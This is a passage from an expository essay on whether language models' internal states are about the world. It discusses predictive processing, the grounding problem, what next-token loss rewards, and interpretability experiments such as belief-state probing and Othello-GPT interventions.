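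Dołęga, in *Moderate Predictive Processing*, suggests that the two sides disagree about the contents of generative models, not about what these structures do. He thinks predictive processing doesn't constrain content enough to settle the disagreement, and he recommends moderation. That seems fair. Predictive processing explains how a system could come to depend on distal causes, and both sides can accept much of this explanation, but deciding whether that dependence amounts to content requires a theory of content.

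### Text as sensory input

Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023), in *Predictive Minds*, apply the theory to language models and treat training text as the model's sensory input. Brains and language models both receive a stream of signals, predict it and change in response to their errors. In both cases the causes of the signals lie outside the stream, and knowing about them would improve the predictions. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that because language reflects the world, a model of language must implicitly be a model of the world too. Like Sutskever's argument, this assumes that there is no easier way to predict well. Experiments are needed to determine whether trained predictors do track hidden causes.

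Kulveit and colleagues also describe how odd this stream would be as a form of perception. They imagine someone whose only sensory input is overheard conversations, which switch every few minutes to different speakers in different years. If this person hears that a woman drew her sword and shouted about heretics, the source could be a history of the Middle Ages, a fantasy novel or somebody playing a video game. The listener has to keep all of these possibilities open to predict the next words, and invented worlds would seem as real as current affairs. Kulveit and colleagues think this helps explain why language models present false statements as fact.

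Learning about the world from words poses a problem with no close parallel in ordinary vision. Light from a tiger reaches the eye regardless of what anyone believes about tigers, but the most immediate hidden cause of the words "a tiger is in the grass" is a writer, who may be wrong or making up a story.

The writer's involvement is partly an advantage. A brain has to work out from patches of light that it is looking at a tiger, but a writer who uses the word "tiger" has already done this and passed on the result. Text also keeps some of the structure of what it describes. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that stories tend to relate events in the order they happened and words for closely related things tend to appear close together. But images and sounds keep far more of this structure, and text contains the writer's errors and omissions as well as their knowledge.

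Some features of things seem easier to recover from text than others. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared language models with human ratings of about 4,442 words, taken from two surveys with 829 and 3,500 participants. Models trained without images resembled people more closely on features unrelated to the senses or movement than on features of how things look, feel or involve the body. This comparison shows what information the models recovered from text, but it doesn't directly show what their states represent. A state could be about tigers while containing very little information about how a tiger looks, as is probably true of many people's thoughts about distant animals.

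Stevan Harnad, who introduced the problem of how symbols get their meaning in AI systems, goes further in *Language Writ Large* (2024), calling indirect grounding through words parasitic on direct grounding through the senses and movement. This is plausible as a claim about where meanings originally come from, because nobody would write informatively about tigers if nobody had ever seen or otherwise detected one. But it doesn't follow that a system trained on such writing has states only about words.

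### A model trained on recorded lives

If the problem with text is that it leaves out sensation, a model trained on sensation should not have that problem. Coelho Mollo and Millière tested this idea with a thought experiment in the 2023 preprint of *The Vector Grounding Problem*. Scientists fit millions of people at birth with a brain implant, the sensorigraph, which perfectly records everything they perceive and every movement they make, including speech. The scientists then train a neural network, the S-model, on the recordings. It receives part of someone's recording, perhaps divided into five-second clips, and learns to predict the next clip. Once trained, it can continue a recording so convincingly that nobody can tell the result from a real one.

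The S-model's states for words would have richer connections with sights, sounds and movements than any text-trained model's could. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that these connections wouldn't make the states about the world. Like a language model, the S-model learns from data that people generated in their own dealings with the world. Connecting a state for the word "tiger" with a state for the look of a tiger only connects one internal state with another, and doesn't explain why either is about the animal. They accept that the recordings contain far more information about the world than text does, but regard this as a difference of degree.

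In the thought experiment, the S-model receives the same signals as a brain, so if the brain's states are about tigers and the S-model's are not, something other than the signals must explain the difference. Accounts of content differ on whether the S-model's states are about tigers. Kiefer and Hohwy's approach, which relies on structure and internal role, seems to allow that they are. Gładziejewski requires the model to guide action, and the S-model only continues recordings. On Shea's theory, the difference that matters is that a person's tiger states helped people get away from tigers, whereas the S-model's states only helped it match a recording.

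### The argument from action

Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI*, argue that animals acquire their models of the world by acting in it. They define a world model as a set of hidden states and a way of predicting how these change, partly because of the agent's own actions. A child learns what "fragile" means by handling things before learning the word. Current AI systems usually learn language first and attach other kinds of data to it later. Pezzulo and colleagues call this training passive because somebody else selects the data.

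Acting helps an animal learn, because it can look for information it lacks and find out what its own movements cause. When an animal moves, its motor system sends a copy of the command to its sensory systems, which use it to cancel the expected effects and detect changes that come from outside. A language model producing text has no comparable mechanism by default. Kulveit and colleagues note that its output becomes part of its input, which is like a person being unable to tell their own actions from outside events.

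An experiment published by Richard Held and Alan Hein in 1963 comes close to a real version of the sensorigraph. They raised kittens in the dark except for sessions in a circular apparatus, where one kitten walked and pulled a second kitten around in a basket. The two saw much the same things, but only the first controlled what it saw. Afterwards the walking kittens avoided an apparent drop and the carried ones did not. This is good evidence that passive vision isn't enough for guiding movement. It is weaker evidence about what the carried kittens' brains represented, since they may have registered the drop without learning to connect it with their own steps.

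The second part of the argument is that some outcomes are good or bad for an animal before anyone trains it, because it has to keep its temperature, energy and other internal conditions within limits. According to Kulveit and colleagues' summary, Pezzulo, Clark and others had argued earlier that this kind of experience gives animals a core understanding and a sense that things matter, on which their later knowledge builds. In a history-based theory, bodily needs have the more specific role of connecting a state's success to food and predators, a connection the S-model lacks.

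But action and bodily needs don't guarantee content about the outside world. The worm *C. elegans*, which has fewer than 400 neurons, has both. In recordings of 109 neurons from a worm that couldn't move, the activity still passed through patterns corresponding to seven kinds of movement, such as going forward, reversing and turning. Pezzulo and colleagues think these internal dynamics mainly represent the worm's own repertoire of movements, not the structure of its surroundings.

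Kulveit and colleagues reply to the earlier version of the argument by saying that passivity is a matter of degree. A language model's outputs affect the world when people follow its plans, other software uses its text or its phrases spread online. *Why simulator AIs want to be active inference AIs* adds that a model can ask a user a question and so bring about the observation it needs. When Kulveit and colleagues wrote in 2023, the effects of a model's outputs rarely fed back into its later training. They expected developers to close this loop, for example by training new versions on conversations with users.

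Training already links perception and action more closely in some robots. Coelho Mollo and Millière cite Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π-series, whose training combines images, language, the positions of the robot's parts and sequences of actions. They argue that at least some of these models' states persist because they help the system choose actions that change the world in the required way. They contrast this with a language model attached to a robot body without further training. The body played no part in selecting that model's states, so it can't explain what they are about.

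Pezzulo and colleagues concede that nobody yet knows which features of animal learning are essential, and that active and passive learners may arrive at similar representations of some domains, such as space. If they do, that would weaken the case that a system has to act to acquire a useful model. It would not settle what the model's states are about on a history-based theory, because two systems could have matching internal maps but have kept them for different reasons, one because the map helped it find food and the other because the map predicted the next signal.

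## What does lowering next-token loss reward?

Pretraining adjusts a language model's weights to lower the loss, which is a simple formula that depends only on the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually came next. We can therefore calculate which differences in the world a model has to register to predict text as well as possible, and which it can ignore without predicting any worse.

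### Loss in bits

The loss on a single token is −log₂ of the probability that the model gave it. A probability of 1/2 means a loss of 1 bit, 1/8 means 3 bits, and 1 means 0 bits. The average over all tokens is the cross-entropy loss. A model's predictions can be used to compress text, and as *Information Capacity* (2025) explains, the cross-entropy equals the expected length of the compressed text per token. A model that predicts better therefore compresses the same text into less space.

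Suppose that only two words can come next in some context, and that the first follows 90% of the time. A model that gives it a probability of 90% has an average loss of

0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) + 0.1 × log₂(1/0.1) ≈ 0.47 bits

A model that gives it 50% has an average loss of 1 bit, and an overconfident model that gives it 99% has a loss of about 0.68 bits. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the true frequencies, and even then 0.47 bits remain. This remainder is the entropy of the text, which no predictor with the same information can avoid. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression*, call the rest of the loss redundancy. It equals the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities Q are from the true ones, P:

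loss = H(P) + KL(P ‖ Q)

Training can reduce only the second term.

### What it costs to merge two world states

In *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, Dalla Riva (2026) uses these facts to work out which differences a predictor has to keep. The approach comes from research on the evolution of perception. Donald Hoffman and colleagues argued that selection for a single task generally favours perceptions that don't match reality, and Marlene Berke and colleagues found in simulations that selection for many tasks has the opposite effect. Dalla Riva treats next-token prediction as many tasks, one for each context.

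In this framework, a "world state" is a way the world might be, not an internal state of the model. Each world state determines the probabilities of the next token in every context. An encoding assigns a code to each world state, and it merges two world states if they get the same code. A decoder predicts the next token from the code and the context.

Suppose newspaper reports of football matches describe two equally likely world states, a home win and a home defeat. After "The home supporters left the ground", the next word is always "happy" or "sad", and "happy" has a probability of 0.9 after a win and 0.1 after a defeat. If the encoding has separate codes for the two results, the best decoder has an average loss of 0.47 bits on this word. If the encoding merges them, the decoder has to make the same prediction in both cases. The best single prediction is the average of the two distributions,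 which gives each word a probability of 0.5 and a loss of 1 bit. Merging therefore adds about 0.53 bits of loss each time this context occurs. If the context occurs once in a thousand tokens and the result affects nothing else in the text, merging raises the average loss by about 0.0005 bits per token.

Dalla Riva proves the general result. With the best possible decoder, the loss for any encoding is

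lowest loss = H(Y | C, W) + E꜀[ Σₓ πₓ JSₓ ]

Y is the next token, C the context and W the world state. The first term is the entropy that would remain if the decoder knew the world state. The second is the extra loss from merging, averaged over the contexts in training. For each code x, πₓ is the probability of the code, and JSₓ is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the next-token distributions of the world states that share it. This divergence is the average KL divergence of each distribution from their average, and it is 0.53 bits in the football example.

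The Jensen-Shannon divergence is zero only if all the distributions are identical. So an encoding has no extra loss exactly when it merges only world states that give the next token the same probabilities in each training context.

### Unwritten facts and spelling habits

Suppose a spectator dropped a coin at some of the home side's wins, and nobody noticed or wrote anything that depended on it. Wins with and without the dropped coin are different world states, but they produce the same text. An encoding can merge them without raising the loss, however large the corpus. Dalla Riva calls two world states linguistically equivalent if no text could distinguish them.

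A particular corpus usually leaves more world states merged than this. Someone might have written about the coin in a diary that never entered the training data. The diary makes the two world states distinguishable in principle, but keeping them apart still doesn't lower the loss of a model trained without it. Adding text to the corpus can make equivalent world states distinguishable, but not the reverse, as long as the old text remains. Likewise, in Williams's example of an unreported change of Poland's capital, merging the old situation with the new one doesn't raise the loss until the news affects what people write.

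Texts can differ even when they describe the same events. Suppose half the match reports come from British writers and half from American ones, and that after "a solid" the British write "defence" 90% of the time and the Americans 10%, with both otherwise writing "defense". Merging the two kinds of writer raises the average loss in this context by 0.53 bits, the same increase as merging wins and defeats caused in the earlier example. A predictor with the lowest possible loss therefore has to distinguish the two spelling habits, although no fact about any match depends on them.

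Dalla Riva's experiments use differences of this second kind. Their world states are the languages of translated books, including *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* in five languages and the *Communist Manifesto* in ten. The events in *Alice* are the same in every translation, but a predictor has to register the language to predict the next characters. For small sets of contexts from these books, the measured extra loss matched the Jensen-Shannon term. This confirms that the calculations work as the theorem requires, but it is not evidence that a model trained on text comes to track the events the text describes.

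### The simplest encoding that loses nothing

An encoding with a separate code for every world state, dropped coins included, also has no extra loss. The theorem so far requires a predictor to keep certain distinctions but doesn't require it to drop any. Dalla Riva therefore adds a measure of complexity, the entropy of the code. The simplest encoding with no extra loss merges two world states exactly when training text never distinguishes them.

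A closely related idea in statistics is the sufficient statistic, a summary of data that keeps everything relevant to a given question. A minimal sufficient statistic keeps only what is relevant. For example, to predict the next toss of a coin of unknown bias from its last hundred tosses, you need only the number of heads, because the order of the tosses adds no information.

*Computational Mechanics* (Shalizi and Crutchfield, 1999) applies the idea to sequences of observations. It puts two histories in the same "causal state" if both give the same probabilities for everything that might follow. Shalizi and Crutchfield prove that the causal states predict the future as well as the complete history, that no equally good set of states is simpler, and that any equally good and equally simple set draws the same distinctions, except possibly among histories with zero probability. Very different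 systems would therefore group histories the same way if they all predicted perfectly and kept nothing unnecessary.

A causal state is a group of histories, and it need not correspond to anything outside the sequence. Shalizi and Crutchfield call it "causal" only in an extremely weak sense, in which one kind of event regularly follows another. In a sequence of match reports, British spelling would help determine the causal state, just as evidence of a home win would.

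Their result also concerns all future tokens, not only the next one. Suppose two detective stories have reached the same sentence, but the clues point to the butler in one and the gardener in the other. If the next word is almost certainly "the" in both, a system that had to predict only that word could represent both stories the same way. It would need to distinguish them before the culprit's name came up.

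A language model will have to predict the name too, but it may not need to keep a running summary of the clues until then. Nearly all language models are transformers, which can look back at earlier tokens through a mechanism called attention. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* that perfect next-token prediction therefore doesn't guarantee that a transformer's final-layer state at each point summarizes everything in the text so far that helps predict what follows. To encourage such summaries, they also train the model to predict its own next state.

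### Keeping the cause or its mark

Lowering next-token loss therefore rewards a model for preserving any difference that affects the text, whether it comes from a football match, a writer's upbringing or a translator's language. The theorem establishes which world states a perfect predictor must distinguish, but not what the codes that distinguish them are about.

The codes in the football example, like the brain's tiger variable, fit more than one description. They could mean "the home side won" and "the home side lost", or "'happy' is likely here" and "'sad' is likely here". Both descriptions will always fit at the optimum, because the simplest encoding with no extra loss merges world states exactly when they produce the same next-token probabilities in training. Each code for what happened therefore also corresponds to exactly one pattern of text.

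If anything, the codes correspond more closely to the text than to the world, since each code fits many world states that differ in ways the text doesn't record. Concluding from this that the codes are about the text relies on the rule that a state is about whatever it has the strongest statistical link with. Anyone who rejects that rule for toads needs a different reason to accept it here. The loss alone doesn't settle the separate question of whether training gives a model's states the function of tracking the cause or the mark.

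The problem gets harder when the world state includes the writer's beliefs. Suppose a reporter sometimes gets the result wrong and always writes what they believe. There are four world states, since the side may have won or lost and the reporter may believe either. The match affects the words only through the reporter's belief, so an encoding could keep the belief and drop the true result without increasing the next-token loss.

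This argument is less damaging to the view that models track facts than it first appears, because it assumes that the encoder has direct access to the reporter's belief, which a real predictor usually lacks. Facts can be useful for prediction because they make the beliefs of many writers similar. For example, a predictor that represents the home side's win can use it to infer what this reporter and dozens of others probably believe.

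### From the best encoding to a trained model

The theorem gives the encoder the world state directly, whereas a language model must infer the probable world state from the text so far. If a match report contains no hint of the result before "The home supporters left the ground", even a model that would make perfect use of the result if it had it can do no better than predict 50% for each word, with a loss of 1 bit. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) makes the general point that increasing the size of the model or its training data cannot take the loss below the entropy of the output given the input.

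*Concept Component Analysis* (2026) gives a theorem for models that have only text. It assumes that hidden variables, which it calls concepts, generate the text. Under certain conditions, next-token training then produces internal representations that linearly encode the log-probabilities of these concepts given the text, so a simple probe could in principle read the probabilities. But a concept can be recovered exactly only if the text leaves no doubt about it. Alaswad, Alrahhal and colleagues (2026) stress in *Why We Need World Models for AGI* that this condition often fails, because different situations can produce similar descriptions. More text may not resolve the ambiguity unless something else favours one interpretation.

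Another idealisation is that Dalla Riva defines a trained model's encoding by its outputs. The model separates two world states if evidence of one leads to different predictions from evidence of the other, in contexts that have some chance of occurring. Activations inside the model may provide evidence about this encoding, but they are not the encoding itself. The theorem therefore establishes which differences must affect a perfect predictor's behaviour, but not how its internal states produce that behaviour. This limits what the theorem can contribute to a debate about the content of those states.

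The framework also fits facts that vary between documents better than facts that stay the same. Match results differ between reports, so predicting a report requires information about which result applies to it. Most of the corpus dates from a time when Warsaw was the capital of Poland, so a model can store that fact in its weights and doesn't need a code to separate it from the alternatives. The loss still rewards storing the fact, because doing so makes "Warsaw" more probable where it comes next.

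Finally, the theorem describes the best possible loss, which training may not reach. Gradient descent, the usual training method, lowers the loss in small steps and could stop at a solution that is good but not optimal. Dalla Riva proves that, with enough data, a sufficiently low loss implies that the encoding keeps every distinction it should. But the proof assumes that each encoding comes with its best possible decoder. The amount of data required also depends on the number of ways to group world states, and just 20 states can be grouped in about 52 trillion ways. Dalla Riva calls this bound mainly conceptual.

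*Learning is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence about real training. The researchers studied OLMo2, a family of language models with available intermediate versions from pretraining. They estimated how much information the models' internal states carried about the preceding text and how much about the text that followed. An optimally compressed state would keep only the information about the preceding text that helps predict what follows.

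The models with 7 billion and 32 billion weights trained in two phases. Their states first gained information about the following text, then slowly lost information about the preceding text that didn't help with prediction, which brought them close to optimal compression. The model with 1 billion weights completed the first phase but then drifted slowly away from the optimum. Across 47 models from several developers, those closer to the optimum tended to do better on benchmarks, with a correlation of 0.52.

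This suggests that large models discard much of what prediction doesn't need, as the simplest encoding would. But the estimates use stretches of at most four tokens, because longer ones occur too rarely to measure, and most of the information in the states was about such short stretches. The study is better evidence that training compresses local word patterns than that it finds the simplest encoding of who won a match.

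### What limited capacity removes first

A model with limited capacity can't keep every distinction that would lower its loss. Dalla Riva represents this by adding a penalty for complexity, β times the entropy of the code. It is then worth splitting one group of world states into two only if

average JS > β × h(λ)

The left side is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two new groups, averaged over contexts. On the right, λ is the share of the original group that goes into the first new group, and h(λ) is the entropy of the split, which is 1 bit when the split is even.

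In the football example, keeping the result gains 0.00053 bits per token, so the best encoding keeps it only if β is below 0.00053. If the spelling habit mattered once in two hundred tokens instead of once in a thousand, keeping it would gain about 0.0027 bits per token. With β at 0.001, the best encoding would then keep the spelling habit and drop the result. A distinction's importance to readers affects the encoding only by changing how predictable the text is.

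The same rule also favours facts that affect many parts of a text. A home win changes the manager's comments, the league table and the headline. If it affected twenty contexts as strongly and as often as the first one, the gain would be about 0.011 bits, but the entropy of the split would still be 1 bit because the same distinction between wins and defeats can serve all twenty. This is perhaps the best case for Sutskever's claim that compressing the statistics of text requires understanding what produces them. But the argument applies to causes with many effects on the text, and these include the writer's nationality.

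Dalla Riva doesn't claim that gradient descent minimises this penalised loss. The rule correctly predicted every merger as β increased in calculations based on Dante's *Commedia* in seven languages, and all but one in those based on the *Communist Manifesto*. These calculations searched for the best encoding directly and didn't use a trained model.

Pan and colleagues tested how a model's capacity affects which facts it learns. They trained models of different sizes on text containing facts about individuals, some of whom appeared much more often than others. The smallest models learned only the facts about the most frequent individuals, and larger ones gradually acquired the rarer facts. Each model size had a frequency threshold below which the model failed to learn a fact, even if it had appeared many times in training.

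In these experiments, the limit is on how much the weights can store rather than on the number of codes, but the order of priority is similar. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) describes regular patterns and arbitrary facts as competing for the same limited capacity, which training uses first for whatever reduces the loss most. Grammar takes priority over a particular person's birthplace because it helps with almost every sentence, while the birthplace helps with very few. A model that lacks the capacity for a fact still produces a grammatical sentence, but with the wrong fact in it.

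### Restoring weak distinctions with a second environment

Some distinctions that matter a lot to people have little effect on the next token. A proof with a subtle mistake may use almost the same words as a valid one. Dalla Riva's examples are mathematical validity, code correctness and consistency across long texts. Training on ordinary text does little to make a model keep these distinctions, especially if its capacity is limited.

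A second training environment, with different tasks, can supply what the first lacks. Let σ² measure how differently two world states affect the correct outputs in an environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. If a share α of training comes from the second environment, the separation in the mixture is

σ²(mixture) = (1 − α) × σ²(first) + α × σ²(second)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model effectively loses any distinction whose separation is below 0.01. Valid and invalid proofs have a separation of 0.001 in ordinary text and 0.2 in an environment where the model has to say whether proofs are valid. Their separation in the mixture passes the threshold once α, the environment's share of the mixture, exceeds (0.01 − 0.001) / (0.2 − 0.001), or about 4.5%. A fairly small amount of training on the right task can restore a distinction that ordinary text barely supports.

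Developers can also apply the second environment by choosing among finished models. They tend to keep, copy and build on the ones that do well on benchmarks or please users. Dalla Riva compares this to natural selection on whole models, as opposed to changes within a single training run. If later models inherit enough from their predecessors, this selection can favour distinctions that next-token loss hardly rewards. It can also favour something that only resembles the intended ability, if that is what the benchmarks reward.

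Dalla Riva tested both routes with very small transformers and code in Lisp, a programming language in which every opening bracket needs a closing one. In the first experiment, the second environment consisted of pieces of code, each followed by a token that indicated whether its brackets balanced. As this environment's share of training rose from zero to 100%, the loss on that token fell from 25.6 to 0.19. The drop is unsurprising, since the models were learning to predict the same token that the test used.

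The second experiment removed these labels. The models trained only on ordinary code, and α was the share of it that still had its brackets. The test measured how much better the models predicted correct code than the same code with its brackets shuffled. With no brackets in training, the difference was near zero (−0.002). It rose to 0.46 when 10% of the code had brackets and to 0.78 when all of it did. When Dalla Riva simulated selection among training recipes, the average share of code with brackets rose from 47% to 89% over 25 generations.

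The second result is more convincing because nobody told the models which code was correct. But with α at zero, the models had never seen a bracket, so the experiment shows that they learned a missing pattern from text that contained it. Recovering a distinction that ordinary text supports only faintly would be a stronger result. Brackets are also part of the text, and neither experiment tests whether a second environment can make a model keep a distinction about something outside the text, such as whether a program does what its user wanted.

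## Do predictors track hidden causes when the causes are known?

Researchers can build a small artificial source of tokens and record what produced each one, whereas nobody can list everything that led to a newspaper article. Researchers can then calculate what an ideal predictor would infer about the source at every point, and look for the same inferences inside a trained network.

### Updating a belief about a hidden state

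A hidden Markov model is a source that is always in one of several hidden states. It moves between them at random, and its current state affects which token it emits. These are states of the source, not of the network that learns from it. One such model, Mess3, has three hidden states and three tokens, A, B and C. At each step it has a 90% chance of staying in the same state and a 5% chance of moving to each of the other two, and then it emits a token. State 1 emits A 85% of the time and B and C 7.5% of the time each. State 2 favours B and state 3 favours C in the same proportions.

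A predictor sees only the tokens. The best it can do is maintain a belief state, which gives the probability of each hidden state in light of the tokens so far. If the row vector η lists these probabilities, then a new token x changes them to

η′ = η T⁽ˣ⁾ / (η T⁽ˣ⁾ **1**)

The entry in row i and column j of the matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ is the probability that a source in state i moves to state j and emits x. The **1** is a column of ones, so the denominator is the total probability of x, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

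Suppose the predictor starts with a probability of 1/3 for each state and sees an A. Its belief state becomes (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). Then it sees a B. The source may have changed state between the two symbols, which changes the probabilities to about (0.773, 0.114, 0.114). Multiplying each by the probability of a B in that state gives (0.058, 0.097, 0.009), and dividing by the total gives about (0.355, 0.593, 0.052). State 2 is now the most likely, but state 1 is still a serious possibility because of the earlier A.

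A belief state about three hidden states is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about one state. The points for all possible Mess3 sequences form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained a small transformer to predict Mess3 tokens, then fitted a linear regression from its final-layer states, each a list of 64 numbers, to the correct belief states. The regression recovered the fractal. It emerged gradually during training, and a regression fitted on 20% of the inputs also worked on the other 80%. When the researchers shuffled which belief state went with which input, all the points collapsed to the centre of the triangle, so the fractal wasn't just a product of the regression.

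For Mess3, though, the belief state can be calculated from the next-token probabilities, which a network has to compute anyway to predict the next token well. The probability that A comes next is about 0.114 + 0.659 × the probability of state 1, so either one can be worked out from the other.

### The same next token but different futures

The Random-Random-XOR process, or RRXOR, avoids this problem. It emits two random bits, then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match, and then repeats. Suppose a predictor knows it has just seen the first bit of a group. The second bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the first was, so the next-token probabilities are the same in both cases. But the first bit still matters because it helps determine the third.

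RRXOR has 36 distinct belief states, many of which give the same next-token probabilities. If the network kept only what it needed for the next token, it would represent those states the same way. Shai and colleagues measured the distances between the network's representations of different belief states. The distances between the true belief states explained these measurements much better (R² = 0.95) than the distances between the next-token probabilities did (R² = 0.31). The network therefore keeps information that it needs only for later tokens.

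The researchers could recover this information by combining all the layers, but they did not find it in the final layer or find all of it in any other single layer. Its absence from the final layer makes sense because that layer only has to produce the next-token probabilities. A simple regression could have failed, since someone has built a transformer by hand that solves RRXOR perfectly without representing the belief states linearly.

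*Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) found a similar division between stages in transformers that predict a walker's path. Each token is a step left, right, up or down by a walker who has to reach a fixed destination in a fixed number of steps. The walker's position and the time contain everything relevant to its future path, but predicting only the next step can take less information. The states just after the first attention stage encoded position and time, and later stages converted these into next-step probabilities. Recurrent networks, which process a sequence by updating a running summary, predicted equally well without a separate stage for position. Whether a network has such a stage therefore depends partly on the kind of network, not only on what it has to predict.

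The RRXOR results show that a network's states can track more than the next token. It is less clear whether they track a hidden cause or a longer stretch of future text. Shai and colleagues point out that infinitely many hidden Markov models can generate the same sequences. Their theory predicts that a network will represent beliefs about the smallest of these models, which the probabilities of all future tokens determine. Hidden parts of the source that never affected the tokens would make no difference. Shai and colleagues also didn't test whether the network uses these representations to carry out the belief updates.

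### Dividing the source into parts

Real text has many causes, and a single belief state covering all their combinations would be very large. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, built a source from five independent parts, three of them Mess3 processes. Each token combined the outputs of all five into one of 432 symbols, with no sign that it had parts. It takes two numbers to describe what the tokens reveal about one part, so describing the five parts separately takes 10 numbers, while describing every combination jointly takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242.

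After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's states, and the parts occupied nearly perpendicular directions. A larger network with 480 dimensions, which had room for the joint description, gave similar results.

The researchers then replaced some tokens at random. An observer can't tell which tokens are genuine, so evidence about one part can no longer be separated from evidence about the others, and five separate descriptions predict less well than a joint one. The networks still settled on about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps, and expanded only later. Training can favour separate descriptions for a while even when a joint one would give a lower loss. But each part's belief state corresponds to exactly one set of probabilities for that part's next output, as in Mess3 alone, so the experiment is better evidence of how networks organise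 information than of whether they track causes beyond their effects on the next token.

### A variable planted in natural-looking text

These sources are very unlike human writing. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) came closer by having an existing language model, the teacher, write ordinary documents while a hidden variable influenced its choice of words. The variable moved around a ring of eight positions. At each token, it had a 95% chance of staying where it was and otherwise moved to one of its two neighbours, so it spent about 20 tokens at a time in each position. Each position had its own direction, which Jerpelea added to the teacher's activations while the variable was there. The eight directions corresponded to unrelated features that the teacher already had.

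Jerpelea trained a new 110-million-weight transformer, the student, on 400,000 of these documents and compared it with an ideal observer given the ring and the teacher's exact word probabilities in every position. Each token gave only about 0.07 to 0.14 bits of evidence about the hidden variable, so even the ideal observer identified the active position 76.2% of the time. A linear probe on the student's best layer identified it 57.7% of the time, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. The probe's R² for the ideal observer's full belief state was 0.49.

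For comparison, one control student learned from text that the teacher wrote without interference. Its states predicted the ideal beliefs poorly, but a probe could still identify the active position better than chance, presumably because the eight features also occur in normal text. A second control student learned from text with the same eight influences, but with jumps to any other position instead of to a neighbour. It reached an R² of 0.41 and an accuracy of about 52% on the ring documents.

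Most of the student's success therefore came from recognising the eight influences, not from learning how they followed one another. The remaining advantage of 0.08 in R² seems to come from the ring. The student and the second control performed equally well before the variable's first move in a document, when information about the ring can't help.

Jerpelea separately tested whether the student arranged the eight positions in a ring. Averaging its states for each position could produce a ring artificially, since text from one position always follows text from a neighbour and some of the earlier state might persist. Jerpelea therefore used only text from before the first move. Of the 2,520 ways to arrange eight items in a ring, the true arrangement fitted the student's states best. In both controls it ranked somewhere in the middle. The ring explained 38% of the variation among the averages,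 so it was only part of how the student arranged the positions. Jerpelea did not intervene on the ring to test its effect on the output.

This is good evidence that a network can pick up a faint hidden cause from realistic text. But the planted variable is a condition of the teacher that the documents don't describe, so it is more like a writer's mood than a fact the writer reports. The student has learned about the teacher, which is an intermediate link in the chain from fact to token, but not about the facts at the start of that chain.

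### Changing the board inside Othello-GPT

The best-known experiment of this kind uses the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A transcript lists only the squares where the players placed discs, so a reader has to work out which discs changed colour.

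In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move from such transcripts. They didn't give it the rules or tell it that there was a board. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorising games can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% on games with any of the four possible first moves when the researchers removed every game with one of those openings from the training data.

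They then trained probes to predict whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes were wrong more than 20% of the time, but slightly more complex, nonlinear probes were wrong as little as 1.7% of the time. On an untrained network, the nonlinear probes were wrong about 26% of the time.

To find out whether the network used this information, the researchers altered its states until the probe showed a different disc on one square. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting each wrongly included or omitted move as an error. The network averaged 0.12 errors per case, compared with 2.68 when they left its states alone. The method worked equally well for boards that no legal game can reach, with 0.06 errors compared with 2.59. No transcript in the training data could have led to such a board, so the intervention can't have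 worked by making the network continue a different game it had seen.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the concern that the nonlinear probes might have computed the board themselves from simpler information in the network. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, largely removed this concern by changing the labels. They labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), rather than by whether it was black or white. With these labels, a linear probe was right for up to 99.6% of squares, compared with about 75% for black and white. To change a disc from "yours" to "mine", they added the corresponding direction to the network's states, which left an average of 0.10 errors.

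These labels suit the prediction task because the rule for a legal move is the same for both players. A network that codes discs relative to the current player can therefore use one procedure on every turn. Its states are still about the board, just as a driver who represents a car as being on their left is still representing the car.

### Patchwork rules and impossible streets

Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, the network often identified all the legal moves at an earlier layer than it worked out the full board. Late in the game, most empty squares are legal moves, so a shortcut may be enough to identify them. But changing the network's representation of the board still changed its predictions in these positions, which suggests that it uses both the board and shortcuts.

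Jennifer Lin and colleagues' 2024 article "OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics" describes a neuron that fires after a move traps discs and then updates the network's representation of their colour, according to the summary in *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026). A collection of separate rules like this is less elegant than a general procedure for Othello, and it may fail in unusual positions. But the network uses these rules to calculate the state of the board, so finding them doesn't show that it has no representation of the board.

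A more serious criticism is that the patches may not fit together. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, show that legal predictions can be very weak evidence that a model tracks the state of a game. They imagine a game in which players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000. A program that picks columns at random, without keeping any record of the discs, would make a legal move on more than 99% of boards.

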